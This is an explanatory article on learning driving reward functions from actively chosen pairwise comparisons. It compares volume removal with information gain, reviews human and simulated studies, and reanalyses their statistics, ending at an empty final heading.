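# Learning driving reward functions from a small number of actively chosen comparisons

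## Learning how someone wants a car to drive from pairwise comparisons

Preference-based reward learning methods infer what a person wants from a machine by showing the person examples of its behaviour, usually two at a time, and asking which is better. Researchers in robotics and machine learning use these methods when nobody can specify good behaviour in advance. Driving is one such case, because many ways of changing lane are safe and legal, and passengers differ over which they prefer.

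Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, applied the idea to simulated driving. Their program constructed each pair of short drives to make the person's answer as informative as possible. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, reduced the waiting time between questions by choosing ten at once. The two papers use nearly the same model of the person.

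### Why comparisons

A reward function assigns a number to a stretch of behaviour, with higher numbers for behaviour the person likes better. A planner can then search for the steering and acceleration that score highest, so any mistake in the function affects the driving. Engineers can try to write the function by hand, but most people can't quantify how much extra speed would justify a closer pass. The usual alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person demonstrates the task and an algorithm looks for a reward function under which the demonstrations are close to optimal.

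Sadigh and colleagues had several reasons for not learning from demonstrations. People struggle to control a robot arm with seven joints at once. Demonstrations cover only the situations the demonstrator encounters, and some of the most informative situations, such as a choice between two bad outcomes, are rare in recorded driving. People also may not want a car to drive the way they do.

The last of these is an empirical claim, which Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, a simulator study they first presented in 2017. In the first session, fifteen students each drove a 9.6-mile simulated route with a steering wheel and pedals, completing 14 set tasks such as merging onto an expressway or turning left at a light. At a later date, they returned as passengers while the simulator drove six of those tasks, grouped into four tests, in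 four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. They were not told that their own driving was among the four. The researchers also changed the scenery, shuffled the order and smoothed the steering, because people in a pilot had recognised themselves by the simulator's quirks.

Basu and colleagues scored how defensive each style was, using measurements such as the gap to the car in front and the speed at an intersection. Participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own (p = .012), and nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one task. Most of them did not realise this. On each task, between 80 and 93% preferred the style they *thought* was closest to their own, but between 46 and 67% failed to identify their own. One participant said of a replay of their own driving that the car had left more room than they would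 have.

The evidence is thin because the study tested only 15 students, in a simulator without motion feedback. They chose among four styles, so the study could not find the style that each would have liked best. The difference was significant on only two of the four tests, and on one test the average preference was more aggressive than the participants' own driving. The degrees of freedom suggest that the analysis counted each person's four tests as separate observations, which would make the p-value lower than data from 15 people can justify.

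A study with better equipment had similar results, though. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) used a high-fidelity simulator with a motion system. Ten of the 42 participants dropped out with motion sickness. The other 32 were driven along rural roads in four styles, one of which mimicked their own. They tended to prefer a more passive style, and the study could not confirm that people prefer a car that drives as they do.

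Some researchers read the literature differently. Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, wrote that studies agree that automated cars that mimic the driver have benefits, including comfort. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, still assume that people would expect such a car to drive much as they do. Part of the disagreement may come from the gap that Basu and colleagues found between perceived and actual driving style, since a person who says they want a car that drives like them may have in mind a calmer driver than they are. The case for comparisons needs only the weaker claim that someone's own driving is an unreliable guide to what they want as a passenger, which the two simulator studies support.

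Numerical ratings avoid this problem, but people find it hard to say whether a manoeuvre was a 6 or a 7 out of ten, and harder to keep the scale steady over fifty manoeuvres. In a post about the 2018 work, the Stanford AI Lab pointed to psychological research suggesting that people choose fairly reliably when they have only a few options to compare. However, a choice between two options carries very little information. In Stanford News' *Stanford researchers teach robots what humans want*, Sadigh said that demonstrations are informative but noisy, while a preference gives at most one bit but is "way more accurate". Because each answer gives so little information, the questions have to be chosen carefully.

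### Earlier work on learning from comparisons

By then, researchers had been training programs on actively chosen comparisons for some years. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) had an expert rank each new demonstration by the learning program against the best one so far. After a couple of dozen rankings, the program performed competently on two test problems, the standard "mountain car" exercise and a simulated cancer treatment.

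In the same year, *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, used pairs of short trajectories that start from the same state, much as the driving papers do. Their program kept a probability distribution over policies (rules for choosing actions), whereas the driving papers keep one over reward functions. It sampled candidate pairs and selected among them, for instance by looking for starting states from which two plausible policies would behave very differently. An automated expert that knew the target policy answered the queries.

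In driving, a question consists of a starting position, the other car's movements and two sequences of controls, all of them continuous. Sadigh and colleagues suspected that a discrete or sampled set of questions would therefore work poorly. Other work on continuous problems had collected comparisons passively. Their contribution was query synthesis, which constructs each question from scratch by continuous optimisation.

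### Trajectories, features and weights

The person judges trajectories. A trajectory, ξ, is a short sequence of states and actions, with a horizon of five time steps in the 2017 driving experiments. The state consists of each car's position, heading and speed, and the actions are steering and acceleration. The starting state and the other car's actions form the scenario. Both trajectories in a question share the same scenario, so any difference between them comes from the controls of the car being judged.

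A feature is a hand-written number that summarises one aspect of the driving. Sadigh and colleagues used five:

| Feature | Value at each time step | Large when |
|---|---|---|
| Road edge | proportional to exp(−c·d²), where d is the distance to the road boundary | the car is near the edge |
| Lane | the same form, where d is the distance to the middle of the lane | the car is near the centre of its lane |
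| Speed | (v − v_max)², where v_max is the speed limit | the speed is far from the limit |
| Heading | product of the car's heading and the road's direction | the car points along the road |
| Other car | a bell-shaped function of the distance between the cars, stretched along the other car's heading | the cars are close |

Bıyık and Sadigh used four, leaving out the road edge. Summing each feature over the time steps gives a list of numbers, Φ(ξ), and the reward is a weighted sum of that list:

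R(ξ) = w·Φ(ξ)

The weights w are the unknowns. A person who hates close passes has a large negative weight on the last feature. Someone who wants the car to stay close to the speed limit has a negative weight on the speed feature, because that feature grows as the car departs from the limit.

A weighted sum is less restrictive than it looks, because the features can be arbitrarily complicated. The Stanford AI Lab noted that they could even come from a neural network, though these experiments used hand-written features. Anything missing from the list, such as how jerkily the car brakes, has no weight of its own, and the method can't learn one by asking more questions.

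Multiplying every weight by ten doesn't change any preference, because the trajectory with the higher reward still has the higher reward. Both papers therefore restrict the weight vector w to a length of at most 1, so the candidates for w fill a ball of radius 1 with one dimension per feature.

### From an answer to a belief

People are not perfectly consistent, so the model gives each answer a probability. Write ψ for the feature difference, Φ(ξA) − Φ(ξB). (The 2017 work writes it ϕ.) The probability that a person with weights w prefers trajectory A is then

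p(A preferred | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·ψ))

The quantity w·ψ is the reward of A minus the reward of B. When it is zero, the person is equally likely to choose either trajectory, and as the difference grows in either direction, the probability of choosing the better one approaches 1. The formula depends on the trajectories only through ψ, so two very different pairs with the same feature difference count as the same question.

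Doubling w does not change which trajectory the person prefers, but it makes their answers more predictable under this formula. The length of w therefore measures consistency, so limiting it to 1 also caps how consistent a person's answer to any given question can be under the model.

Learning starts from a uniform distribution over the ball, with no weight vector likelier than any other. Each answer then changes the distribution by Bayes' rule:

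p(w | answer) ∝ p(answer | w) · p(w)

The result is the belief, and it serves as the starting point for the next question.

Suppose there are two features, lane keeping and heading, and four candidate weight vectors, each with probability 0.25. Trajectory A scores 2 higher than trajectory B on lane keeping and 1 lower on heading, so ψ = (2, −1). The person chooses A.

| Weights w | w·ψ | Probability of answering A | Belief after the answer A |
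|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | −2 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Each value in the last column is the probability in the third column multiplied by 0.25, then divided by the total of the four products, which is about 0.47. (Volume removal, the rule for choosing questions, uses the total before division.) One answer nearly doubles the probability of (1, 0) and cuts that of (−0.6, 0.8) to about a quarter, but it eliminates none of the four candidates. A person who cares only about heading, with weights (0, 1), would still answer A about 27% of the time, which would move the belief in the wrong direction until later answers corrected it.

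In both papers, the algorithm as run replaces the smooth curve with a cruder one that makes it faster to draw samples from the belief. After the answer A, it multiplies the probability of each weight vector by min(1, exp(w·ψ)). This factor is 1 for vectors that favour A and falls exponentially for the rest as w·ψ becomes more negative. In the example, the belief becomes roughly 0.40, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05, so (0.6, 0.8), which favours A only slightly, is now as probable as (1, 0).

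### Measuring how close the belief has come

Checking whether the belief ends up near the true weights requires knowing those weights, which is easy in simulation. The experimenters pick a set of true weights, have a simulated person answer according to them, and compare the learned weights with the true ones. They measure the match with the alignment score, m, which is based on the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights. A cosine of 1 means the two point in the same direction, 0 means they are at a right angle, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

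The papers compute it differently. Sadigh and colleagues take the cosine for every weight vector in the belief and then average:

m = E[ w·w_true / (|w| |w_true|) ]

Bıyık and Sadigh average the weight vectors first, giving ŵ = E[w], and take a single cosine:

m = ŵ·w_true / (|ŵ| |w_true|)

The two formulas can give different scores for the same belief. If the true weights are (1, 0), the belief in the example after answer A scores 0.63 under the 2017 formula and 0.81 under the 2018 formula. The 2018 formula averages the vectors first, which lets errors on opposite sides of the true direction cancel, so a widely spread belief can score well as long as its centre points the right way. The 2017 score drops when the belief is spread out as well as when its centre points the wrong way. A score of 0.8 in one paper therefore cannot be compared with 0.8 in the other.

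The two scores also differ before any answers come in. Under the uniform prior, the 2017 score is exactly 0 by symmetry. The 2018 score is undefined because the average of the whole ball is the zero vector, which has no direction.

Both versions compare the weights rather than the resulting drives. Two weight vectors can be separated by a fairly large angle and still rank the same trajectory highest, while two that are close together can rank a pair of trajectories differently if their rewards are nearly equal. For a real person, there are also no known true weights to compare against, so Sadigh and colleagues asked the participants in their human study to rate the resulting drives on a seven-point scale.

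## How the method chooses the next comparison

The 2017 program repeats four steps for every question:

1. Draw a set of sample weight vectors from the current belief.
2. Search for the scenario and the two sequences of controls whose comparison would remove the most volume from the belief.
3. Show the person the two drives and record the answer.
4. Multiply the belief by the probability of that answer under each weight vector.

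### Volume removal

"Volume" means the total of the belief before it is rescaled to sum to 1. In the example with four candidate weight vectors, the belief starts with a total of 1. After answer A to the question ψ = (2, −1), the four products add up to 0.47, so the answer removed 0.53. Answer B would have removed 0.47.

Nobody knows the answer in advance, so Sadigh and colleagues score a question by the smaller of the two removals:

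score(ψ) = min{ E[1 − f_ψ(w)], E[1 − f_−ψ(w)] }

Here f_ψ(w) is the probability that a person with weights w prefers trajectory A, f_−ψ(w) is the probability that they prefer B, and E is the average over the belief. The question ψ = (2, −1) scores 0.47.

By contrast, when ψ = (1, 2), A is better than B on both lane keeping and heading. A is the more likely answer under all four candidates, with an average probability of 0.81. The answer A would therefore remove only 0.19, which is the question's score.

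Because the probabilities of the two answers sum to 1, the score is the predicted probability of the less likely answer. It is highest, at 0.5, when the person is equally likely to choose either trajectory under the current belief.

### Constructing the pair

The program can't pick ψ directly, because most lists of numbers don't correspond to any pair of drives. A car that moves towards the centre of its lane has to turn, which also changes the heading feature, and it can change its speed only by a limited amount in five time steps. So the program searches over the scenario and the two control sequences. With two controls per time step, the two sequences contribute 20 numbers. The equations of motion turn the controls into trajectories, and subtracting one trajectory's features from the other's gives ψ.

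To score a pair, the program also needs averages over the belief, and after a few answers these have no simple formula. It replaces them with averages over M sampled weight vectors (Bıyık and Sadigh used 1,000):

E[1 − f_ψ(w)] ≈ (1/M) Σ (1 − f_ψ(wᵢ))

The samples stay fixed while the search adjusts the controls, so each term is a function of ψ alone, and the chain rule shows how a small change in steering angle affects the score. A quasi-Newton optimiser can use these slopes, and the curvature it estimates from them, to increase the score. It may stop at a local optimum, where no small change to the pair improves the score but a very different pair would.

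The samples come from an adaptive Metropolis algorithm, a random walk through the ball of possible weight vectors. At each step it proposes a nearby vector and accepts or rejects it based on the ratio of the belief at the new vector to the belief at the current one. Because the algorithm uses only this ratio, the program never has to normalize the belief.

The walk works well because the belief is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards. Such a distribution has no separate peaks where the walk could get stuck, and efficient algorithms exist for sampling from it. The uniform prior and the logistic formula for an answer are both log-concave, and multiplying log-concave functions gives another one, so the belief stays log-concave however many answers the person gives.

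Sadigh and colleagues start the walk at the belief's highest point. Finding that point with the logistic formula would take a separate optimisation after every answer, so they replace the formula with the cruder min(1, exp(I w·ψ)), where I is +1 for the answer A and −1 for B. This function equals its maximum of 1 at w = 0 for every question. Any product of these functions is therefore also at its maximum there, so the walk can always start from zero.

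### What the 2017 guarantee covers

Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general, so the program greedily picks the best next question without planning further ahead. Sadigh and colleagues proved that this greedy method removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy if it asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions. For ε = 0.05, ln(1/ε) is about 3, so the greedy method removes at least 95% as much volume in 30 questions as the best strategy does in 10.

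The proof uses adaptive submodularity, a form of diminishing returns: on average, asking a question later never removes more volume than asking it earlier. For any objective that has this property and never decreases, a known theorem guarantees that l greedy steps achieve at least a fraction 1 − exp(−l/k) of what the best strategy achieves in k steps. Setting l = k ln(1/ε) makes this fraction 1 − ε, which gives the result.

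The proof does not account for sampling error or for the optimiser failing to find the best pair. It also does not establish how many questions the method needs. If the car's dynamics allow only uninformative pairs, even the best strategy makes little progress, and the greedy one may make less.

### Two identical trajectories

A more basic problem with the objective is that a pair of identical trajectories achieves the highest possible score. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues proved this in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019).

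When the two trajectories are the same, ψ = 0, and every candidate weight vector gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The question scores 0.50, which is higher than both real questions in the example. But the answer provides no information, because it halves the unnormalised probability of every candidate, and rescaling restores exactly the belief the program started with.

The guarantee is still mathematically valid, but it loses most of its value. After ten comparisons between identical options, the answers have removed 99.9% of the volume, yet the belief is unchanged. No strategy can remove more on average, so the "best adaptive strategy" in the theorem may be one that only compares identical options and gains no information.

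Bıyık and colleagues argued that volume removal still works in practice because its optimisation problem is non-convex. The search can stop at a local optimum, where the pair may be more informative than the highest-scoring choice, a pair of identical trajectories.

Another possible explanation is that the 2017 program used the replacement formula, min(1, exp(I w·ψ)), to choose questions as well as to update the belief. Under that formula, an identical pair multiplies every candidate by 1, removes nothing and scores 0, so identical pairs would have been the worst choice available and the flaw would never have arisen. The published descriptions don't settle whether the program chose questions this way or with the logistic formula, which has the flaw. Sadigh and colleagues introduce the replacement to speed up sampling but write it with the same symbol, f, that appears in the selection objective,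 and Bıyık and Sadigh reuse their notation. If the program did choose questions with the replacement, the guarantee would not apply, because its proof uses the logistic formula and needs the two answers' probabilities to sum to 1.

Pairs that are similar but not identical are also a problem. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, with every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally plausible. Using volume removal, the robot would ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The answer would rule out half the possible speeds if the person could tell the two apart, but nobody could see the difference.

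### Information gain

Their correction was to choose the question whose answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights the most. Entropy, H, measures uncertainty in bits, and a choice between two equally likely answers has an entropy of 1 bit. The information gain of a question can be written as

gain(ψ) = H(answer) − E[ H(answer | w) ]

The first term is the uncertainty about the answer under the current belief. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known, which under the model is the person's own indecision. For two identical trajectories, both terms equal 1 bit, so the gain is 0. For ψ = (2, −1), the first term is almost 1 bit and the second is 0.72 bits, so the gain is 0.28 bits.

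| Question ψ | Volume removal, logistic formula | Volume removal, replacement formula | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.28 bits |
| (1, 2) | 0.19 | 0 | 0.03 bits |
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 bits |

Subtracting the second term favours questions that people can answer. Suppose that, under the current belief, either answer is about equally likely for each of two questions. In the first, the trajectories are almost equally good under every candidate weight vector. In the second, half of the candidate weight vectors strongly favour A and the other half strongly favour B. Volume removal scores the two questions about equally, but only the second has a large information gain, because a person with any of those weights would find the choice easy. Information gain therefore needs no separate term for easiness, and calculating it takes the same order of computing time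 as volume removal.

Measuring questions in bits also allows a stopping rule. A designer sets a minimum gain for each question, for instance to account for the person's time, and the program stops when no question exceeds its minimum. With a minimum of 0.1 bits, the program would still ask ψ = (2, −1) but not ψ = (1, 2).

Information gain has no known theoretical guarantee, as later work by Bıyık and others acknowledged. Bıyık and colleagues originally claimed a guarantee much like the 2017 one, because information from a fixed set of questions has diminishing returns. But the method chooses each question based on earlier answers, and diminishing returns can fail in that setting.

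### The 2019 experiments

Bıyık and colleagues first compared the two objectives in simulation on four tasks: an abstract linear system, the driving simulator, a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm reaching among obstacles. For each task, they generated 500,000 questions from random actions and chose from that pool instead of synthesizing each question as the 2017 method did. One hundred simulated people with random weights answered according to the logistic model.

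Choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than volume removal on all four tasks. It also led to fewer wrong answers, meaning answers that went against the simulated person's own reward function. On the driving task, the simulated person gave an average of 3.5 wrong answers with information gain and 5.3 with volume removal, and the other tasks showed similar gaps. The difference was especially large in the early questions.

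The researchers also tried adding an "About Equal" option. This fixes the flaw in volume removal because a person who sees two identical drives will often choose that option, so the possible answers are no longer equally likely. Volume removal improved, but information gain still did better.

The simulated people behaved exactly as the learning program assumed, so the tests with real people matter more. Fifteen people answered questions about the driving and tossing tasks, and 12 answered questions with a physical Fetch robot. Each person answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. After each question, they rated how easy the choice was on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the two options apart.

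People found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks (p < .005). They also reported fewer indistinguishable pairs, and the difference was significant for driving (p < .05) and tossing (p < .005). Participants in those two tasks then compared two trajectories, each optimised for the reward function learned with one of the methods, and preferred the one from information gain (p < .05). The researchers left the Fetch robot out of this comparison because optimising its trajectories would have taken too long.

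The samples are small, and the test of easiness treated the two sets of ratings as independent even though the same people gave both. The final comparison is the most useful result because it concerns the resulting behaviour rather than how pleasant the questions were, but it covers only 15 people and 15 answers per method.

### Objectives since 2019

Information gain has since become the usual baseline, and researchers now criticise it too. One criticism is that it tends to favour extreme contrasts, because the logistic model of a person's answers treats them as more reliable, without limit, as the trajectories grow further apart. In the example, doubling the feature difference to (4, −2) raises the gain from 0.28 to 0.57 bits.

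In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026), Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues argue that real people also struggle when two options have too little in common to compare. In their model, a person prefers whichever item is closer to an ideal point, and the noise in each judgement grows with the item's distance from that point. Under this model, the pairs that maximise information gain are moderately far apart. Like the 2017 program, theirs constructs questions in a continuous space. It centres the pair on the current best estimate of the ideal point and separates the two items along the direction in which that estimate is most uncertain. They applied it to synthetic data, text summaries and tuning a simulated mobile robot, but not to driving.

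A second criticism is that exact weights are the wrong target. Different weights can produce the same behaviour, which is also a problem for the alignment score. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) points out that a method that maximises information gain still uses questions to tell such weights apart. If a feature matters in only a few rare trajectories, uncertainty about its weight counts as much as uncertainty about the weight of a feature that affects nearly every comparison.

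Ellis and colleagues let the designer choose a measure of how similarly two reward functions behave, such as whether they predict the same answers or rank trajectories alike. Ideally, the program would choose the question that brings the learned function closest to the true one by this measure. The true function is unknown, so the program draws pairs of weight vectors from the belief and treats one of each pair as the truth. It then picks the question after which the pairs would agree most on average. Once all the plausible weight vectors imply the same behaviour, further questions have no value, even if the weights remain uncertain.

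Tests of this method used artificial data with 15 features, a simulated feeding robot and Reddit comments. Each time, the program learned in one setting and had to apply the result in another, for example by learning from comments about pets and then judging comments about philosophy. The method beat information gain by up to 85%. This is good evidence for using it when the learned reward function will be applied somewhere new, such as when a car learns in a simulator and drives on a road. The evidence is weaker for learning and driving in the same setting, and all of the answers came from simulated people.

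The most recent proposal, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), still chooses questions by information gain, but first revises what the robot has learned from demonstrations. People who demonstrate a task tend to neglect some features while they concentrate on others, which leaves the robot with misleading beliefs about the neglected ones. The method estimates which features the person taught well, keeps what the robot learned about those, and discards what it learned about the rest. It also uses a language model to estimate which features are irrelevant, and sets their weights near zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty then concerns the neglected features, so maximising information gain produces questions about them.

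The program can also show the person which features to focus on. The response formula then multiplies each feature's contribution to w·ψ by a number representing how much attention the person is paying to that feature, which is 0 if the person ignores it.

In simulations with a robot arm, the revised starting belief improved the reward of the chosen trajectories by an average of 13.0% after five questions, compared with ordinary information gain. The largest improvement in any configuration was 30.8%, after four questions. In a study with 12 people, the revised belief and the explanations each improved learning significantly (both p < .001), and the explanations also made the questions easier to answer (p = .002).

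Merker and colleagues told these participants what the robot should care about and scored the results against that goal, so the study measured how well people could convey an assigned preference, not whether the robot learned their own. The program also received the correct list of neglected features, so it didn't have to estimate it. In simulations where the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, performance with explanations peaked after a few questions and then fell, because answers about one feature don't show how to trade it off against the others. One participant similarly objected that they preferred to balance the features themselves.

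## What the 2017 driving experiments measured

Sadigh and colleagues first used a simulated driver, whose true weights they knew, to compare their method with two simpler ways of choosing questions. They then ran a small study in which real people answered the questions and rated the resulting drives.

### The simulated driver

The simulation had two cars on a road, a horizon of five time steps and the five features described earlier. The simulated person had a hidden set of weights and always chose the trajectory with the higher reward. After 200 answers, the belief had concentrated close to the hidden weights. The learned weights were negative for closeness to the road edge and positive for lane keeping, with a strong preference for pointing along the road and a slight one for keeping to the speed limit.

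The problem is easier when the person makes no errors, because the program never has to recover from a wrong answer. Error-free answers also hide volume removal's difficulty with pairs of almost identical options, because someone who computes both rewards exactly can still choose the better one.

Sadigh and colleagues called their first baseline "non-active", though its questions depended on earlier answers. For each question, it picked a scenario uniformly at random, drew two weight vectors, w_A and w_B, from the current belief, and asked the person to compare the best drive under each. The team chose this design because completely random driving would have been too easy to beat. The baseline never checked whether the answer would be informative. Two different weight vectors can have the same best drive, and the two vectors become more alike as the belief narrows.

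Like the full method, the second baseline, "non-synthesis", chose questions to remove as much volume as possible. It picked the best question from a sampled set, whereas the full method adjusted the scenario and controls continuously.

The full method had higher alignment scores than both baselines, with p < .0001 in each case. Sadigh and colleagues reported t(1999) = 122.4 against the non-active baseline and t(1999) = 35.4 against the non-synthesis one. These values are very large for a simulation of this kind, and the reason may be that the test counted every question in every run as a separate observation. Ten runs of 200 questions would then produce 2,000 pairs of scores, which matches the 1,999 degrees of freedom. If so, the test overstates the certainty of the result, because the score changes little from one question to the next and a run of 200 questions therefore provides far fewer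 than 200 independent observations.

Dividing each t-value by the square root of 2,000 gives the average lead in standard deviations of the paired differences. The last two columns below show a cautious recalculation that assumes ten independent observations with the same average lead and spread.

| Baseline | Reported t(1999) | Average lead, in standard deviations | t with ten observations | p with ten observations |
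|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-active | 122.4 | 2.7 | 8.7 | < .0001 |
| Non-synthesis | 35.4 | 0.8 | 2.5 | about .03 |

The advantage over the non-active baseline easily remains statistically significant. The advantage of synthesis is less certain, and under this calculation it would not remain significant after correcting for two comparisons. A test that pools all 200 questions also does not measure the size of the lead after ten or twenty, which is as many as most people would want to answer.

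### Removing the car's dynamics

Sadigh and colleagues also ran a version in which the algorithms could choose any feature difference, ψ, without having to find two drives that produced it. All the methods did better overall. Choosing questions actively still helped, but synthesis no longer did better than searching a discrete set.

The paper's explanation is that ψ has only five components, so a sampled set can cover the possibilities fairly well, and a discrete search can't get stuck at a local optimum. Real questions come from the much larger space of scenarios and controls, and the car can't produce every value of ψ. There, the benefit of continuous optimisation outweighed the risk of local optima.

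The case for constructing each comparison from scratch depends on how good the alternative set of prepared drives is. The program learns only from ψ, the difference in features between two drives, so the set doesn't need to cover every possible steering sequence if it covers the useful feature differences. Later researchers often used large sets prepared in advance, as Bıyık and colleagues did in 2019. The 2017 results are stronger evidence for choosing informative comparisons than for constructing each one from scratch.

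### Ratings from real people

In the human study, each participant answered ten questions. The program started from a reference distribution over the weights and adjusted it using the answers. In the simulation, it had started from a uniform distribution.

Participants rated three drives, each optimised for a different weight vector. The first vector was the average of the learned belief. The second was a slightly altered version of the first, to test whether small changes would make the driving worse. The third was heavily altered, to check that people could tell the learned driving from something substantially different.

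Participants preferred the driving from the learned weights. This shows that people could use the system to get reasonable driving, which was the study's stated purpose. It does not show that actively chosen questions work better than other questions for real people, because every participant used the active method.

The result also doesn't show how much the ten answers contributed. The reference distribution may already have described driving that most people like, in which case altering its weights would have made the driving worse even before anyone answered a question. Testing this would have required participants to rate a drive based on the reference distribution alone.

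This concern is more serious because most participants ended up with very similar learned weights. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledged that they had not shown that people could use the method to personalise a car, and blamed the limits of their features and simulator. Ten answers may also have been too few to move the belief far from its starting point.

### How few comparisons are enough

If the program starts with no information about five weights, it needs at least eight questions to guarantee an estimate whose cosine with their true direction is at least 0.9. A single estimate is that accurate for only about 0.7% of all possible directions, and k answers can lead to at most 2ᵏ different estimates, so fewer than eight answers can't cover every direction. For a cosine of 0.95, the minimum is ten. Reaching these minimums would require error-free answers and questions that split the remaining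 possibilities perfectly, so a real system that starts with no information needs more than ten.

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, measured how many more. They used a similar driving simulation with four features and the 2017 version of the alignment score. Their program, DemPref, first uses a demonstration to form a rough belief about the weights:

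p(w | demonstration) ∝ exp(β w·Φ(ξ_D))

Here ξ_D is the demonstrated trajectory and β represents how well the person demonstrates. Weight vectors that give the demonstration a high reward become more probable, and the program then uses volume removal to choose its questions, as before.

On the driving task, the 2017 method needed 30 questions to match the score that DemPref reached with one demonstration and ten questions. It needed 35 on a lunar-landing game and 20 on a simulated robot arm. The description of the experiment gives a limit of 25 questions, which conflicts with the figures of 30 and 35. Palan and colleagues observed that learning from comparisons is slow to find the right region of weights, but quick and accurate within that region. The reference distribution in the 2017 human study would have provided the same kind of head start as a demonstration.

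These demonstrations were better than a car would get from its owner. The simulation produced them by optimising the true reward function, so they reflected the preferences the program had to learn. People seem to want a car to drive more defensively than they do, so a demonstration of their own driving could make the program's initial belief about their preferences wrong. Poor demonstrations caused problems on the robot arm, where starting with three demonstrations worked less well than starting with one, but better than starting with none.

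Palan and colleagues also tested DemPref on a physical robot arm with 15 people. Each person trained the robot once with five demonstrations, and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Participants judged that the robot did the task better after the training with comparisons, and they preferred to train it that way (both p = .02). No group used comparisons alone, so the evidence that comparisons need the help of a demonstration comes only from simulation. Several participants complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for the program to generate each question.

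Another way to need fewer questions is to learn more from each one. In Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, the program asks which drive the person prefers and then which feature was most responsible for the preference. It treats the second answer as noisy evidence about the weights too:

p(feature f | w) = exp(β w_f |ψ_f|) / Σᵢ exp(β wᵢ |ψᵢ|)

A person is likely to name a feature as the reason for their choice if they give it a large weight and the two drives differ substantially on it. In the earlier example with ψ = (2, −1), the answer A raised the probability of the weights (1, 0) from 0.25 to 0.47. If the person adds that lane keeping was the reason, the probability rises to 0.64 with β = 1.

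Basu and colleagues tested this on driving with seven features, including a preference for the right-hand lane. They prepared 7,000 questions from 40 scenarios and 19 plausible reward functions, and every drive was the best under some reward function. Ten students with driving experience answered 20 questions of each kind. The students then compared the drives learned by the two methods in each of ten new scenarios, and chose the one learned with feature questions 74% of the time. They also rated those drives higher on whether they matched what the students wanted and whether the students would like to ride in the car.

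The gain required more work from participants, because each combined question has two parts. A choice among seven features can carry up to 2.8 bits, compared with 1 bit for a choice between two drives, so 20 combined questions can provide much more information than 20 comparisons. Participants did not seem to mind the extra work, and rated the usefulness of the feature questions 5.8 out of 7 on average. The study compared the two methods only after 20 questions, but it shows that 20 comparisons alone left considerable room for improvement.

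In a pilot with a few people, comparisons were also more reliable when accompanied by a feature question. Basu and colleagues estimated β, which multiplies the reward difference in the response formula, at 1.6 for comparisons alone and 5.65 for the combined questions. For a reward difference of 0.5, people would therefore choose the better drive 69% of the time with comparisons alone and 94% with the combined questions. Thinking about the reason for their choice may have helped people, but the combined method also tended to select pairs that differed on only a few features, which are easier to compare.

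Basu and colleagues' simulations included an option to answer "I don't know" to the feature question. For one set of true weights, this option raised the probability assigned to weights close to the true ones from about 0.6 to 0.8. When the program also accounted for possible "I don't know" answers while choosing questions, that probability fell to 0.23. The researchers had expected a better model of the person to help, and suspected that it interacts badly with volume removal.

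### Features that nobody wrote down

More questions would not have fixed every problem in the 2017 human study, because participants may have differed partly in ways that none of the five features measured.

Katz and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, addressed this in the same driving task by keeping the hand-written features and adding one computed by a neural network, which they trained on the person's answers. They argued that a representative set of features is hard to design by hand, and that a poor set can produce a model that misjudges the person's preferences or does the task badly.

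A neural network could also replace the weighted sum entirely. The difficulty is that choosing informative questions requires a belief over the unknown numbers, and a network has thousands of them instead of five. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, reduce the problem by allowing the network's parameters, θ, to vary only in a limited number of directions:

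θ = Az + θ*

In this formula, θ* is a starting set of parameters from a short period of ordinary training, z is a list of 200 numbers, and the matrix A converts changes in z into changes in the full network. The program keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over z and updates it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an uncertain quantity as new measurements arrive. It can then draw many plausible networks with little computation and choose the question with the highest information gain.

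Zhou and Biyik gave each method 60 questions on 12 simulated control tasks, including walking robots, a robotic hand and mazes, but no driving. Their method predicted held-out answers as well as or better than four other ways of representing uncertainty in a neural network. It was also about five times as fast as training a group of separate networks, a common alternative.

Zhou and Biyik tried three rules for actively choosing questions, and information gain was the only one with which all five methods did at least as well as they did with random questions. The other two rules chose the question on which the sampled networks disagreed most, or the one whose answer was most uncertain. The uncertainty rule is similar to volume removal, which scores a question by the probability of its less likely answer. The advantage of active questions in the 2017 simulation may therefore not carry over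 to neural networks, particularly with volume removal, the rule that Sadigh and colleagues used.

Most of the answers in these experiments came from simulated people with a known reward function. When Zhou and Biyik used answers from a crowd of human annotators, no method predicted those answers well. They attributed this to the annotators' differing preferences, which a belief with a single peak can't represent. A car that learns from one owner would avoid that problem, but households often share cars.

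### Close weights and good driving

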